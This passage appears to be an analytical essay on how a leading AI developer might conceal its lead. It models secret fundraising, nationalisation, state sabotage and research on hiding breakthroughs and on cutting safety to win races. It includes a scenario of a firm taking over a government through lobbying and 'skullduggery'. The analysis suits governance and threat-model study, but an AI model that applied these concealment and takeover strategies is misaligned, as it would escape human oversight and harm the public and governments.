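A leader that sells in secret needs to know how much it can earn before somebody notices. The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose every dollar of hidden sales carries the same small risk, k, of exposing the leader, and nearly all the revenue is profit. The chance of raising a sum B unseen is then

P = exp(−kB)

If k is one exposure for every $2 billion of sales, the leader's chances are these:

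| Sum raised | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 95% |
| $500 million | 78% |
| $1 billion | 61% |
| $3 billion | 22% |
| $5 billion | 8% |
| $10 billion | 0.7% |

The formula doesn't include time, so a leader that takes ten years to sell $10 billion worth of games has the same 0.7% chance as one that takes a single year. Selling more slowly helps only if it attracts less attention per dollar, which is plausible for a games studio whose output would otherwise look too large for its staff.

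Waiting is also risky, because suppliers and employees can expose the project even in a month when it sells nothing. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a secret site has a 59% chance of staying hidden for one year. A leader that raises $1 billion through sales within a year then has a 36% chance of staying hidden throughout. Spreading the same sales over four years lowers that chance to 7%.

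A large gift may be much safer than sales. If one backer provides the entire $10 billion and has a 5% chance of talking, the leader has a 95% chance of staying hidden from everyone else, at least until it spends the money.

The leader doesn't always have to raise the whole sum in secret, since it can sell openly once it is exposed. Suppose it needs $3 billion and is exposed after raising the first billion. If open sales bring in $50 billion a year, it can raise the other $2 billion in about two weeks. If rivals need six months to catch up, that leaves enough time to rent hardware, which takes three months. But a leader that needs eighteen months to build a data centre has to stay hidden for at least the first twelve, so it has to pay for much of the construction with money raised in secret.

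### Ending a lead without copying it

The examples so far assume that rivals respond only by developing the technology themselves. They may have a quicker way to stop the leader, in which case the time that takes replaces C. If a government takes over the firm one month after exposure, the eight months in the first example shrink to three, and the owners lose control of the rented computers just as the computers arrive.

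Shulman expected governments to nationalise the firm, and he called it absurd to suppose that the firm could carry on without interference. In the 2008 debate he said governments seemed less likely to knowingly permit private emulation than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Nationalisation ends the firm's lead but may extend the country's, because the state can supply hardware at once.

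In the comments on Katja Grace's reading-group guide, Christiano wrote that he expected an economically dominant firm to have its productive assets taken by force, even if it had only sold good products. He thought this much more likely than the firm starting to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. War requires large investments in people and equipment, and AI seemed to him better suited to production. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in a war against an unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

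Kokotajlo thinks this misjudges how a firm would deal with a government. In his *Review* he imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, assisted by its technology and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against the United States. A firm that succeeded would have little to fear from nationalisation. But it would need time and some influence before officials understood what it had, so this plan also depends on the secret coming out late.

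A foreign government can sabotage the leader, though it can't nationalise it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would act if another openly sought a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state refrains from seeking a monopoly because it knows that rivals will disable its project if they find it threatening enough.

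"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres or power plants. According to the paper, a state needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. Hidden sabotage is hard to recognise because training results are unpredictable even without interference. An insider or a hacker could make the finished model disappointing, and the developer might blame its own methods.

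Burying the data centre would protect it from missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, so the eighteen months in the example would become four and a half to seven and a half years. The cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Spies could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction. An eight-month lead would run out before the data centre was finished.

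A saboteur has to find the project and believe that it is dangerous, but unlike an imitator, he doesn't have to understand how it works. Keeping the method secret therefore does little against sabotage, though it protects a leader well against copying. Even a modest delay could stop the leader from reaching the next stage in time. Stuxnet set Iran back by about six months, and the leader in the rental example has only five months to spare.

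Hendrycks and colleagues may underestimate how hesitant states are. They mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. In a related objection in 2008, Hanson argued that emulation would spread as other cheaper technologies do, because people profit from it, and that those who expect a total war help to cause one. Shulman replied that he would prefer treaties backed by inspection, but that without them everyone would have to trust the leader's motives.

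Rivals also need to know when to sabotage a project, and they get little warning if a developer finds a better method that runs on computers it already owns. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones, possibly carried out by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

Exposure can also make rivals drop restraints they had accepted. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can either race or develop more slowly for safety. Each firm learns that the other has started racing only after a delay. If the danger from racing is low, mutual restraint fails regardless of the delay. If the danger is moderate, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm gain too much by racing unseen. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last regardless of the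 delay. If a leader relied on its rivals' caution, they would speed up as soon as they discovered that it was racing.

### When hiding a breakthrough pays

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study firms that have made a breakthrough but don't yet have a finished product. Two firms compete for a prize that goes to whichever finishes first. Each can develop the product with an old technology or search for a new one that would speed up development. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and license it to the other firm, or keep it secret.

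Suppose two firms are racing, and finishing takes 36 months on average with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes 20 months on average, and finishing with it takes another 6. Firm A finds it first. If firm B knew, its best choice would be to abandon its search and use the old technology, which would give it a 14.3% chance of winning. If B doesn't know, it keeps searching, and its chance is only 11.5%. Secrecy therefore raises A's chance of winning by almost three percentage points, because B wastes time looking for something A already has.

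To get this advantage, A must give up the licence fee. With these figures, hiding beats licensing only if the prize is worth more than 162 times what each firm spends in a month. If each firm spends $100 million a month, A would hide its breakthrough for any prize above about $16 billion. This assumes that A may keep using its discovery even if B later patents the same thing (the prior-use defence). Kim and Poggi find more generally that firms conceal breakthroughs when the prize is large enough and this protection is strong enough.

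A prize worth trillions of dollars would easily meet that condition. But firms in this model never run out of money, so they don't need the licence fee to stay in the race, whereas a poor leader might. Firm B also already believes that the new technology is possible, and news of A's success makes it stop searching, which is the opposite of the effect that news of Hiroshima had. For a technology that few sponsors believe in, such as brain emulation in Hanson's scenario, news of a success would start a search, so hiding it should be worth much more than three percentage points.

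Firms may also be least willing to share their largest breakthroughs. Jansen (2023), in *Share to Scare*, considers two competitors without patents, where anyone can copy a disclosed technology for free. A firm that reveals how efficient it is may persuade its competitor to produce less, but the competitor may also copy the technology and produce more. As the technology gets better, the risk of copying grows faster than the benefit of scaring the competitor. In some circumstances, one firm therefore shares its middling technologies and hides its best and worst. A leader could similarly sell or publish enough to look formidable while keeping its main advance secret.

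Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask how secrecy affects the risk of disaster. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has some level of capability and decides how much of it to spend on safety, which makes its project slower. If the winner has spent too little on safety, it may cause a disaster that hurts both. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its spending on safety, and the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

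P = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m measures how much a small advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning. Suppose two equal states each have a 90% chance of using the technology safely if they win. One of them cuts corners on safety, which lowers this chance to 70% but raises its performance by 0.2. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 55%, and its chance of winning and then using the technology safely falls from 45% to 38%. If m is 10, its chance of winning rises to 88%, and its chance of winning safely rises to 62%.

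Information about the rival can make a technology race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. Earlier work by Armstrong and others found openness more dangerous, but it assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the better performer always wins.

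A leader that is far ahead might therefore calm a race by showing how far ahead it is, while one that is barely ahead could make its rivals reckless by doing so. Revealing a lead is safer for the states in the model than for a real leader, because those states can learn how capable a rival is without learning anything that helps them build.
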